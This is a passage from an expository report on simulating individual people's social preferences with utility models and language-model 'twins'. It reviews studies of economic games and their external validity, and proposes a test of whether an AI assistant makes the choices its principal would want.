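The people in *Twin-2K-500* would be well suited to a test that separates these explanations, because the dataset already includes their statements about themselves and their hypothetical choices. Researchers could build one twin of each person from the statements alone, another from the hypothetical games alone and a third from both, then have the people play the games twice for real money. If the twins built from statements ranked people no better than demographics did, but those built from hypothetical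 choices did much better, the statements would be the weak point. If all three kinds of twin did badly even though people made much the same choices both times, either the model would be failing to use the information it had, or the survey would be missing whatever governs people's behaviour when money is at stake.

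## Simulations built from a person's past choices

Researchers can also base a simulation on a person's past choices instead of self-descriptions. They observe some of the person's choices, infer the preferences that best explain them, and use those preferences to predict a new choice. Economists do this with a *utility function*, a formula that gives each outcome a number for how much someone values it. Researchers can also put the inferred preferences, or the past choices themselves, in a language model's prompt.

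### From one rejection to a prediction

In the best-known formula for fairness, which Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999, people value their own payoff and dislike gaps in either direction:

*U* = own payoff − *α* × disadvantage − *β* × advantage

Disadvantage is how far the person is behind the other player, and advantage is how far ahead. Only one can be above zero at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead, so *α* is at least as large as *β*.

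Suppose Ruth is a responder in the $10 ultimatum game, and $3 is the offer at which she doesn't mind whether she accepts or rejects. Accepting leaves her $4 behind the proposer, and rejecting leaves both with nothing, which has a utility of 0. Therefore

3 − *α* × (7 − 3) = 0, so *α* = 0.75

If another offer gives Ruth $4 and the proposer $8, its utility is 4 − 0.75 × 4 = 1, so she should accept. If the proposer gets $10 instead, the utility is 4 − 0.75 × 6 = −0.5, so she should reject the same $4.

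A simpler rule, that Ruth rejects anything below 30% of the total, makes the same predictions for every offer of this kind. The formula is more useful when the alternative isn't zero for both players. If Ruth can choose either $4 for herself and $8 for the other player or $3 for each of them, the formula gives the first option a value of 1 and the second a value of 3. It therefore predicts that she will give up a dollar to remove the gap, while the 30% rule makes no prediction.

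The inference is fragile, though. If a researcher offers only whole dollars and Ruth accepts $3 but rejects $2, her *α* could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.75. She should still accept $4 when the other player gets $8, but she should accept $4 when the other player gets $10 only if her *α* is below 0.67, and her choices don't show whether it is. Small changes in the lowest acceptable offer also have a larger effect on *α* as that offer approaches an even split. A lowest acceptable offer of $4 implies an *α* of 2, and $4.50 implies 4.5, so someone who shifts from one to the other between sittings appears to have become more than twice as averse to being behind. Ruth's rejections also provide no information about *β*, because a low offer never puts her ahead.

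### Gifts that the linear formula cannot explain

A dictator game does put the person ahead. If a dictator gives *g* dollars out of $10, up to an even split, the utility is

*U* = (10 − *g*) − *β*(10 − 2*g*) = 10(1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*g*

Until the split is even, each extra dollar given changes the dictator's utility by 2*β* − 1. The dictator therefore gives nothing if *β* is below 0.5 and $5 if it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the dictator is equally happy with any gift from $0 to $5. The formula also predicts that the strongly altruistic students in Zurich would give nothing, because they would pay at most 86 cents to give someone a dollar, and in the dictator game that costs a full dollar.

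Real gifts are often in between. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gift of $25 out of $100 among 10,335 players, most of them students whose classes used the games for teaching.

One way to explain a gift of $3 out of $10 is choice noise. With a *β* of 0.45, giving $3 instead of nothing lowers utility by only 0.3, so a slightly inconsistent person might do it. With a *β* of 0.1 it lowers utility by 2.4, which is a much less likely mistake. The other way is to change the formula so that large gaps hurt disproportionately:

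*U* = own payoff − *b* × advantage²

With *b* = 1/16, the best gift is exactly $3, which leaves the dictator $4 ahead.

These explanations fit the same gift but predict different later choices. The noisy version predicts that the person's gift will vary a good deal if they play again. The squared version predicts that they will give $3 again and will stay $4 ahead when the total changes, giving $8 out of $20 and nothing out of $4. One choice therefore isn't enough to identify the right formula, and a simulation with the wrong one can match all the past choices it was built from and still mispredict the next game.

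### Kindness, and scores for social value orientation

Charness and Rabin (2002) describe the same trade-offs through the weight a person puts on the other player's payoff. Bruhin and colleagues used this kind of formula for their students. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, this weight is *β* when the person is ahead and −*α* when they are behind, so Ruth's weight is −0.75 when she is behind. Charness and Rabin also allow the weight to be positive when a person is behind. Fehr and Schmidt rule this out, but most of the Zurich students had a positive weight when they were behind.

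Their formula can also lower the weight after the other player has behaved badly. Without such a term, a researcher may mistake retaliation for a dislike of inequality. Suppose Ruth's threshold is $3 when a proposer chooses the split but $2 when a random draw does. The $3 threshold gives an *α* of 0.75 and the $2 threshold gives 0.33, so the difference of 0.42 is her response to the proposer. A simulation that used 0.75 in both cases would make her reject a random offer of $2.50, which she would actually accept.

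Social value orientation, the measure that Bakker and Dijkstra retested after three months, takes a less detailed approach. In the "slider" version by Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), people make six choices among ways to divide points, and the researcher turns the average amounts into an angle:

angle = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

Someone who averages 80 for themselves and 65 for the other person has an angle of about 27°. An angle near 0° means they mostly maximised their own payoff, and 45° means they gave the other person as much as they kept. The angle is quick to measure, but a single number cannot represent the separate weights a person gives to being ahead, being behind and having been wronged.

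### Learning from one choice at a time

An assistant would see its principal's choices arrive gradually, and some of them would be mistakes or exceptions. It can handle this by keeping a probability for each possible set of preferences and revising it after each choice:

probability of preferences after the choice ∝ probability of the choice given those preferences × earlier probability

Suppose Omar's *β* is either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability. He chooses between $8 for himself with $2 for someone else, and $5 each. The unequal option is worth 6.8 to him if his *β* is 0.2 and 4.4 if it is 0.6, while the even split is worth 5 either way. Under the choice rule that Bruhin and colleagues used, with a sensitivity of 1, he takes the $8 with probability 0.86 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. If he takes it, the probability that his *β* is 0.2 rises from 0.50 to 0.71. If he takes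 it again, the probability rises to 0.85. If he then chose the even split once, the probability would fall but stay above 0.50.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) found that people learn about each other in roughly this way. Participants chose between pairs of payoffs, with each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5, and also predicted other players' choices over repeated rounds. Random payoffs help separate altruism from dislike of inequality, which a dictator game with a fixed total cannot do. The updating model predicted participants' guesses better than non-Bayesian models. It also beat more than 15,000 models in which observers sort others into types.

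That last result is about how people think of others, so it doesn't contradict Bruhin and colleagues' finding that people's own choices fall into a small number of types. Stanley and colleagues also compared 526 formulas for people's own choices. In the best one, most people gave a stranger's payoff a positive weight but valued their own about nine times as much. People disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. Their sensitivity to a gap in payoffs also grew more than proportionally with its size, as in the squared formula above.

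Participants initially expected self-interest to dominate, which was correct, but wrongly thought that others would mind being behind more than being ahead. An assistant that started with the same mistaken belief would correct it only after observing enough choices. After two or three, the belief would still have a large effect on its predictions.

### Putting measured preferences into a prompt

A researcher can give a language model a person's measurements and have it play the game, instead of calculating choices from a formula. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) used 21 behavioural indicators for each of 1,000 US adults from an earlier study with real payments. The indicators included altruism, trust, reciprocity, willingness to punish, and dislike of having more or less than others. Each simulated player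 received one person's indicators, age, gender, country and reasoning test score, and played an ultimatum game over 100 coins.

Without this information, the models accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. When they had it, they rejected more low offers, and their acceptance rate rose gradually with the amount offered, as it does among people. The table gives the distance between simulated and human choices in hundredths, so a lower value means a closer match.

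| Model | Responder, no indicators | Responder, 21 indicators | Proposer, no indicators | Proposer, 21 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.289 | 0.090 | 1.13 | 0.923 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.141 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 0.227 | 0.172 | 1.49 | 1.15 |

GPT-4o's responder distance fell by about 69%, but its proposer distance by only 18%. Gemini did better in both roles with six indicators than with all 21, so adding indicators did not always help.

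Proposers are harder to simulate because their offers also depend on what they expect responders to do. Suppose Omar is splitting $10, cares only about money, and is certain that a $5 offer would be accepted. If he thinks a $3 offer has a 60% chance of acceptance, it would earn him $4.20 on average, less than the $5 he would keep by offering half, so he offers $5. If he thinks the chance is 80%, the $3 offer would earn him $5.60 on average, so he offers $3. His preferences are the same in both cases, so measuring them would not reveal which offer he will make.

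Kitadai and colleagues took the indicators and the human game choices from different groups of people, so they could compare only distributions. Their results don't show whether an agent with Ruth's scores would make Ruth's choices.

Accurate scores help only if the model acts on them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether agents follow 24 written profiles, which told them how to prioritize their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The agents played a public goods game and two related dilemmas about shared risks and shared resources. The researchers then estimated each agent's preferences from its play and compared them with its instructions. They also estimated how far ahead each agent planned and how erratically it chose, because an agent that plans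 badly can look selfish without having selfish preferences.

The estimated preferences broadly followed the instructions, but the weights differed between models and between games. The researchers also measured the agents' preferences with 15 standard tasks, many of which economists use with people. Those measurements did not consistently predict how the agents played, but a model fitted to an agent's play in one dilemma was still useful for predicting its play in another. An assistant can therefore go wrong either by having the wrong preferences for its principal or by having the right ones in its prompt and acting on something else. A test that only compares its choices with the principal's cannot show which of these happened.

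### Training a utility into the model

Another way to make a model act on given preferences is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated the best choices in economic games under two utility functions and trained versions of GPT-4o on them. The first function values only the player's own payoff. The second adds a concern, after Kant, for what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. A standard form of it is

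*U* = (1 − *κ*) × own payoff + *κ* × own payoff if the other player did the same

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $8, $6, $4 and $2, someone with a *κ* above 0.5 cooperates whether they expect the partner to cooperate or defect. So at these payoffs, the function can't represent a person who matches their partner's choice.

The original GPT-4o cooperated too readily and responded little to incentives. Small training sets moved each version towards its intended behaviour, and also changed how it behaved outside the games. When two simulated firms set prices under a prompt that tacitly encouraged collusion, the original model charged the most and the Kantian version the least. When the prompt emphasised competition, the Kantian version charged less than a self-interested firm would in equilibrium.

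This makes it plausible that a developer could estimate one person's utility function, generate choices from it and train a model on them. But Lu and colleagues took two functions from economic theory rather than estimating a real person's. The pricing result is also a reason for caution, because preferences measured in small games with strangers would affect business decisions, where the same person might want something quite different.

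### Models trained on what people did

Researchers can also leave out the utility function and train directly on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each training example is a transcript of one participant's session, and the model learns to predict each choice from the instructions and everything before it. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model likewise learned from other participants' answers.

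Centaur's average loss for participants it had not trained on was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the person's choice, so these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.64 and 0.56. Specialised psychological models had an average loss of 0.56, but the researchers fitted them with one set of parameters for all participants. Part of Centaur's advantage over them might therefore come from adapting to the participant during the session, which a twin must do.

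Predicting the next choice in a session is easier than predicting a choice in a new game, because a model can copy the participant's recent choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* questions whether Centaur depends on this copying. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) summarises earlier work in which Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the prompt contained little more than the history of choices.

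They then examined 14 smaller models trained on the same data. They replaced the details of what participants saw and the outcomes they received with generic text, but kept the participants' choices. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and pushed their predictions below chance. So the models use the content of the task, at least in the experiments tested.

Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter original on new participants in familiar experiments, but the larger models were clearly better on unfamiliar experiments. A small personal model might therefore predict a person's choices well in familiar kinds of decisions but badly in new ones.

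Psych-101 consists mostly of experiments on learning and individual decisions. Its creators planned to add economic games and information about individual differences later. Centaur predicted choices in an economic game experiment outside its training data, but that is different from predicting how fair a specific person will be in one game from their choices in another.

### What assistant training does to human likeness

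In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced a larger collection, Psych-201, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They used it to compare base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. Nearly every assistant has gone through this further training, called post-training.

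Post-trained models almost always predicted people less well than the base models they came from. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that process images. These effects are small, but the gap for instruction-following versions of the Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

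The post-trained models' single best guess was right less often than the base model's, so the problem isn't only that they give the most likely answer too often and miss the variation in what people do. Training towards correct or helpful answers seems to change which answer the model rates as most likely, which may be a source of the hyper-rationality in survey-based twins. Additional training can also improve predictions. Centaur, which was trained further from a base model, predicted people better than that model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that weren't in its training data.

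The researchers also added information about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores, but this had almost no benefit (−0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations). The transcripts already contained the participant's earlier responses, so the personal details could help only if they added something those responses did not reveal. The result suggests that a short profile adds little once a model has a person's earlier responses. Personal details might help more in predicting someone's first choice in an unfamiliar game.

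Post-training can also change how strongly a model reacts to a profile. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), the average size of these reactions after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base model's. In one model, training strengthened the effects of most attributes but weakened those of gender. A developer who calibrates a principal's profile on one model would need to recheck it after an update.

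### Predicting a game the model has not seen the person play

Few researchers have tested directly whether a language model can use a person's earlier game choices to predict that person's choice in a different game. Jackson and colleagues came closest. They described simulated players to GPT-4.1 with scores from 1 to 5 for altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5", which gives 3,125 possible combinations. For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five games or roles, they hid one choice, found the combination of scores that best reproduced the person's other choices, and had GPT-4.1 play the hidden game with those scores.

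They compared the errors with those of a machine-learning model that predicted the hidden choice from the same person's other choices. That model had an advantage because it had also learned from how other people played the hidden game.

| Prediction | Average error relative to the machine-learning model |
|---|---|
| Scores fitted to the person's other games | 1.11 |
| Choice of a randomly drawn person | 1.43 |
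| Random number within the allowed range | 1.73 |

The method came within 11% of a model trained on the hidden game, which is impressive because it never saw anyone play that game. The result is weaker evidence that the scores capture individuals, because a randomly drawn person is a weak baseline and the main comparison does not include guessing the median for everyone.

The fitted scores may be no more accurate than guessing the median choice for every person, just as the prompt-based simulations of Park and colleagues did not beat the sample average. If people's choices were spread evenly over the range, the median would be off by three-quarters as much as a random person's choice. That would reduce the error from 1.43 to about 1.07, slightly better than the fitted scores. Real choices cluster at certain amounts, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

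Average error also doesn't show whether the predictions ranked people correctly within each game. Bruhin and colleagues' preference types helped predict trustworthiness in new games, but they came from 117 paid choices per student and a formula designed for the purpose. Jackson and colleagues had between four and seven other choices per person, many of them unpaid. Nobody played the same game twice, so the data don't show how well a perfect simulation could do.

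With so few past choices, it is easy to get a good fit. When the researchers replaced the economic traits with irrelevant ones, such as a preference for the colour orange, fitting a single irrelevant score still brought simulated players much closer to the choices used for fitting. Changing the score changed how GPT-4.1 played, so the fitting procedure could pick whichever score happened to match. With two or more scores, the economic traits fitted better than the irrelevant ones, so their meaning did contribute to the fit.

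Using more traits, at least up to four, generally gave a closer match to choices the researchers had already seen, but in seven of the ten games and roles, one or two traits best predicted the hidden choice. This suggests that a handful of choices supports only a coarse description of a person, and that a more detailed one begins to fit chance variation in those choices. The researchers picked the best number of traits for each game after seeing the errors, so the 1.11 figure is somewhat optimistic.

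## What a game test can show about an assistant's model of its principal

Suppose a twin predicts most of Ruth's choices in games that it has never seen her play. It is tempting to conclude that an AI assistant with the same information would treat her customers and suppliers the way she wants. That conclusion depends on five claims:

1. The twin matches Ruth's choices in the games.
2. Those choices reflect fairly stable preferences.
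3. The same preferences guide her real dealings.
4. The assistant acts on the same model of her that the twin used.
5. Ruth wants the assistant to act as she would.

The best argument for relying on a game test is that the alternative is usually no test. An untested assistant still has to decide whether a customer can pay late, and it will do whatever its model does by default. Games are easy to run and have a definite answer to check against. The five claims also don't have to be certain. If a wrong decision would cost Ruth a few dollars and she can reverse it, the assistant only needs to do better than the default. But any of the claims can be false while the others are true, and a good score directly supports only the claim that the twin matches her choices.

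### Testing one twin instead of a method

Most of the scores that researchers report are averages over many people, so they rate a method of building twins. Nobody can calculate a within-game correlation for Ruth alone, because her choice in one game is a single point. If real and simulated choices follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the simulation puts a person on the correct side of the average with probability

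½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

with the arcsine in radians. This is 56% for a correlation of 0.20 and 73% for 0.66. Neither figure tells Ruth whether her own twin gets her right. A weak method can produce a good twin of someone whose choices happen to be easy to predict, and a strong method can fail for someone unusual.

In Park and colleagues' study, the prompt-based simulations predicted game choices no more closely than the sample average did, so a developer shouldn't assume that a new user's twin works. The developer has to test it on many of that user's held-out choices. If each choice has two options, the number needed is roughly

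*n* = {[1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)}²

where *p*₀ is the accuracy the twin has to beat and *p*₁ is its true accuracy. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a twin that is no better than *p*₀ to 5% (a one-sided test), and the 0.842 gives a twin with accuracy *p*₁ an 80% chance of passing. Both come from the normal approximation.

| Twin's true accuracy | Accuracy to beat | Choices needed |
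|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | About 37 |
| 70% | 60% | About 142 |
| 65% | 60% | About 583 |

A model that knows nothing about Ruth may reach the 60% baseline just by predicting what most people choose. Such a model would get all five games right about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so five games are too few to show that an assistant beats the baseline.

The figure of 142 applies if the baseline's accuracy is already known. If the test has to measure that accuracy on the same choices, the number needed depends on how often the baseline's predictions differ from the twin's. If they differ on 20% of choices, with the twin right on 15% and the baseline right on 5%, the test needs about 122 choices. If they differ on 30%, with the twin right on 20% and the baseline right on 10%, it needs about 184.

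Ruth can play fewer games if the researcher compares them another way, because models can make predictions before she plays anything. The researcher could collect both sets of predictions for a large pool of games and ask Ruth to play only the games where the predictions differ. If the twin is right in three-quarters of those, about 23 choices are enough. The result would show which of the two predicts her better, but not how often the twin is right overall.

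All of these numbers hold only if the choices are independent. Ten similar questions about the same partner provide less evidence than ten different ones. If choices come in groups of ten and the twin's successes within a group correlate at 0.1, the researcher needs 1.9 times as many choices (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 270 instead of 142.

### From stable choices to real dealings

People's choices are somewhat stable on retest, and their choices in different games also tend to be correlated. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, had participants at the London School of Economics play seven short games for money. About two-thirds of the pairs of decisions were significantly correlated. People who accepted ultimatum offers more readily tended to give less in other games. These correlations suggest that some of the same preferences underlie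 choices in different games, although playing all the games in one session may have inflated the agreement.

The researchers then tested whether those preferences carried over to behaviour outside the games. On another day, after an unrelated task, participants left the laboratory with £30 in notes and coins. Each then met a research assistant who made one of five requests.

| Request | People observed | Share who agreed or gave money |
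|---|---|---|
| Help carry two large, light boxes | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Donate to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Donate to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Donate to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared eight game decisions with these five behaviours and with a sixth measure that pooled the three donations. Only one of the 48 correlations was significant, though chance alone would produce two or three. The games' correlations with how often people said they had helped others in the past were not much stronger, and none was above 0.2.

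The samples were too small to rule out a modest relationship. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. Detecting a true correlation of 0.14 with 80% power would take almost 400 people. Also, when 88% of people agree to carry the boxes, a game has little variation to predict.

A realistic figure for the correlation between games and field behaviour is 0.14. The published version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, adds a meta-analysis of earlier research. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report its main results in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*: 39.7% of the correlations were significant, and the average was 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance. This average may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than a failure to find one.

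Wang and Navarro-Martinez also tried to improve the prediction by making a dictator game more like the situation it was meant to predict. Their participants came mostly from a university in Barcelona and played one or two versions of the game, with about €5 to divide. A few days later, as they crossed a square on campus, a collector asked them to donate to a different charity from the one in the games. A few weeks after that, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

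| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant receives the money | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity receives it | About 0.18 | 0.14 |
| A charity receives it, and the player has earned the money | About 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, with a collector asking in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Having people earn the money made the largest difference. In the version with a collector, the game explained 43% of the variation in donations, compared with 4% for the standard game. That is a lot for a single choice to explain, but the game had become very similar to the behaviour it predicted. Neither the game nor donations in the square predicted interest in volunteering (for donations, the correlation was 0.02 among 366 people), although interest was measured by clicks on an unsolicited email, which is a crude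 measure of willingness to help.

This suggests that a test for an assistant should resemble the work it will do. A game about late payment, in which Ruth risks money she has earned, should be a better guide to how she treats customers than a game in which she shares a windfall with a stranger. The late-payment game may be a poor guide to how she divides the cost of a holiday with friends.

The best evidence that games measure something broader than behavior in the games themselves comes from *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). The researchers recorded people's helpful acts over 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but they predicted much better when the researchers combined more rounds and more acts.

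A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose one game choice correlates at 0.14 with one act, two rounds of the game correlate at 0.44, and two daily acts correlate at only 0.10. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the average of *k* rounds and the average of *m* acts is

0.14 × √[*k* / (1 + 0.44(*k* − 1))] × √[*m* / (1 + 0.10(*m* − 1))]

With 7 rounds and 14 acts, this is about 0.48, so a weak correlation between single choices is compatible with a real disposition that shows up in both.

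If Ruth wants her assistant to be about as generous as she is over a year, a good measure of her disposition may be enough. But if one harsh reply could lose her an important supplier, the assistant has to get that reply right, and it won't help her that its errors average out over the year.

Most of this evidence is also about giving and helping. None of the requests in London or Barcelona involved extending credit or responding to a broken promise, so they don't test whether a person's trust or retaliation in a game carries over to business.

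Researchers haven't agreed on the situations in which each game should predict behaviour. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that a game's defenders can therefore say it was never meant to predict a behaviour if it fails to, or find an analogy afterwards if it succeeds. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 linked the games to some real setting. These settings included friends splitting a restaurant bill equally for dictator games, and labour relations and investment for trust games. The links are researchers' expectations and don't prove that the games predict behaviour in those settings, but a developer could use such a list to decide which tasks each game should predict before seeing the results.

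### When the assistant differs from the twin

Ruth learns little about her assistant from even an accurate twin if the two run on different models. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), four models played the same games and differed from one another as well as from people. Qwen offered more than people do in the ultimatum game but contributed less to a public good, while DeepSeek contributed more. Twins tend to stay close to their base model's usual answers, so the same profile of Ruth could lead to different choices on these two models.

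The gap between a model's play and a person's may grow after the first move. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in trust games. The models resembled people in how much trust they placed at the start of a one-shot game, but differed more when they had to repay trust or play several rounds. A test with only opening moves would miss this difference, which matters because much of an assistant's work is replying to people it has dealt with before.

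A model's default can also work against its principal. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that an early version of ChatGPT, making decisions for real participants, always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In the ultimatum game, it made higher offers than people did and accepted lower ones. If Ruth's assistant did this, her business partners would get some of the money she would have kept. These models are old, and current ones may have different defaults, but the developer still has to measure them.

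Using the same model and profile for the twin and the assistant removes much of the mismatch, but their instructions may still differ. A twin has to answer as Ruth, while an assistant has to help Ruth and usually stay polite to everyone else. The word "dictator" in a prompt may also lead the model to give textbook answers that an ordinary email about an unpaid invoice would not. The safest course is to test the assistant itself, with its normal instructions and memory, on messages that look like its usual work.

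### Whether the principal wants a copy

Copying Ruth's choices keeps the assistant from replacing her idea of fairness with its developer's. But people don't always endorse what they do. Ruth may send an angry reply and regret it, or undercharge a friend because she finds it awkward to ask for the full amount. She might delegate these decisions because she wants them handled differently.

Other people may also judge an assistant's choice differently from the same choice made by its principal. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied this with 2,658 people in the UK and the US. Participants rated how socially appropriate choices were, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), and could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating. The bonus encouraged them to report what they thought others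 approved of, which the researchers used to measure social norms.

In the first experiment, either a person or a language model to which a person had delegated the decision acted as dictator and divided £10 with a recipient. Participants rated an even split most appropriate in both cases. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when the model made them, including every split that left the dictator with more than the recipient.

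The ratings only partly support the interpretation that people expect a model to be fairer than its principal. The even split lost 0.20 points, almost as much as a gift of £4, which lost 0.21, and a gift of nothing lost only about 0.10. People may simply dislike a model making the decision at all. A completely selfish split also has little room to lose points, because people already rate it so low. The differences are modest, since neighbouring answers on the scale are 0.67 points apart.

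In the second experiment, participants rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. They rated rejecting offers of 6 or more out of 10 as 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate when a model had made the offer, but there was no significant increase for low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see a high offer from a model as unfair to the principal, whose money the model is giving away. On that interpretation, an excessively prosocial assistant breaks a norm even though the recipient benefits.

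When the model was the responder, participants judged its rejections much as they judged a person's. So people may more readily accept an assistant that turns down a bad deal on its principal's behalf than one that decides how to divide the money.

These ratings describe what people consider appropriate, not what a principal wants. Ruth might want a tougher negotiator than most people would approve of. Or she might want her assistant to be more generous than she is, to protect her reputation.

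Experiments on delegation come closer to showing what principals want, because participants choose whether to hand over a decision that affects their own pay. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, 2,905 people played five games, and some of them could let ChatGPT decide for them. They delegated 38% of decisions when the other player would know and 41% when the other player wouldn't. They delegated the decision whether to trust more than half the time, but delegated only about a quarter of decisions in a game where cooperating pays well if the partner cooperates too.

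Some participants could first personalise the model by answering seven either-or questions, such as "selfishness or altruism". They delegated about as often as those who could not (39% compared with 40%). This is only weak evidence that people weren't mainly looking for a copy of themselves, because seven crude questions can't capture much of a person. Participants who delegated also didn't have to write a justification, so some may have delegated to avoid the effort. The figures show that people are willing to hand over such decisions, but give little evidence of how they want the model to decide.

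The experiment also shows that "act as I would" can be ambiguous. People treated partners differently when ChatGPT was deciding for them:

| Choice by the other player | Partner decides in person | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
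| Average return after receiving 6 in the trust game | 2.55 | 2.35 |

In this trust game, the first mover pays 2 units and the experimenter triples them to 6. Trusting earned 0.55 units on average when the first mover decided in person, but only 0.35 when ChatGPT decided. Someone who dislikes risk might trust in the first case but not in the second. If Ruth is like this, an assistant that copied what she does in person would trust when she wouldn't want it to, even though it had her preferences exactly right. Testers have to ask her what she would choose if she knew that an assistant would act for her and whether the other player would know this.

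### A test for one principal

A researcher could test these claims together by running Ruth's own assistant through a set of choices designed around its job:

1. Before the test, Ruth and the researcher list the decisions the assistant will make, such as splitting costs, giving customers more time and answering suppliers who let her down. The researcher turns them into several hundred two-option choices with unpublished rules and payoffs. The partners include strangers, friends and people who have treated her well or badly. The stakes range from a few dollars to the largest amount the assistant will handle.
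2. The assistant predicts each choice and states how confident it is. The same model does this twice more, once with no information about Ruth and once with only her demographics. The researcher stores all the predictions before Ruth plays.
3. Ruth makes about 150 of the choices, drawn at random and spread over several days. The researcher pays out a few of them with real partners. For dealings that nobody can stage with real money, the researcher uses past decisions from her records that the assistant has never seen.
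4. Two weeks later, Ruth repeats about 40 of the choices.
5. Where the assistant's choice differs from hers, the researcher shows her both without saying which is which, and asks which one she would want an assistant to make for her.

The retest shows how accurately any assistant could predict Ruth's choices. If she picks her preferred option with probability *q*, she gives the same answer twice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A repeat rate of 80% implies a *q* of about 0.89, so even a perfect model of her would be right only about 89% of the time. With 40 repeats this estimate is rough, because the repeat rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

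Ruth can use the assistant's stated confidence to decide when it should act alone. Suppose a wrong choice costs her $20 and an interruption costs her $2 of her time. The assistant should then ask whenever it is less than 90% confident, because a 10% chance of losing $20 also costs $2 on average. This works only if its confidence is accurate. If it stated 90% confidence on 50 choices and got 40 right instead of about 45, the researcher would have good reason to think it was overconfident.

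Ruth's verdicts show when she prefers the assistant's wrong prediction to her own choice. An assistant that is right 70% of the time will differ from her on about 45 of the 150 choices. If she picks its version in 20 of those, it predicted her wrongly but may still have served her well. The researcher should report both how often the assistant differs from her and how often she then prefers its choice, since an assistant could also become good at making choices that look admirable afterwards.

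### What a pass or a fail would license

If the assistant beats both baselines, its confidence is accurate, and Ruth usually endorses its choices, she could reasonably let it handle decisions like the tested ones, at similar stakes, and have it ask her when it is unsure. She could then check a sample of its decisions and widen its authority if she endorses them.

A pass would not justify letting Ruth's assistant negotiate a contract many times larger than anything in the test, or settle a dispute in her family. It also wouldn't show that the assistant understands her reasons, although correct predictions across many kinds of partner would make a lucky match less likely. The result would no longer apply if the developer changed the model, or if Ruth's circumstances changed enough to alter her choices.

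A failure can have several causes, and they call for different responses. If Ruth's answers vary a lot, more data about her may not help much, and the assistant should ask her more often. If she is consistent but the assistant does no better than the demographic baseline, it isn't making good use of what it knows about her. If it predicts her well but she rejects its choices, she needs to tell it what to do differently. And if it does well in the games but badly on her past business decisions, the games are the wrong test for that work.

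A failed short test is weak evidence that the assistant is bad. With 37 choices and a 50% baseline, an assistant whose true accuracy is 60% would fail about two times in three. Ruth could reasonably keep an assistant that fails the test, have it draft replies for her approval, and add each of her decisions to the record until there are enough to test it again.
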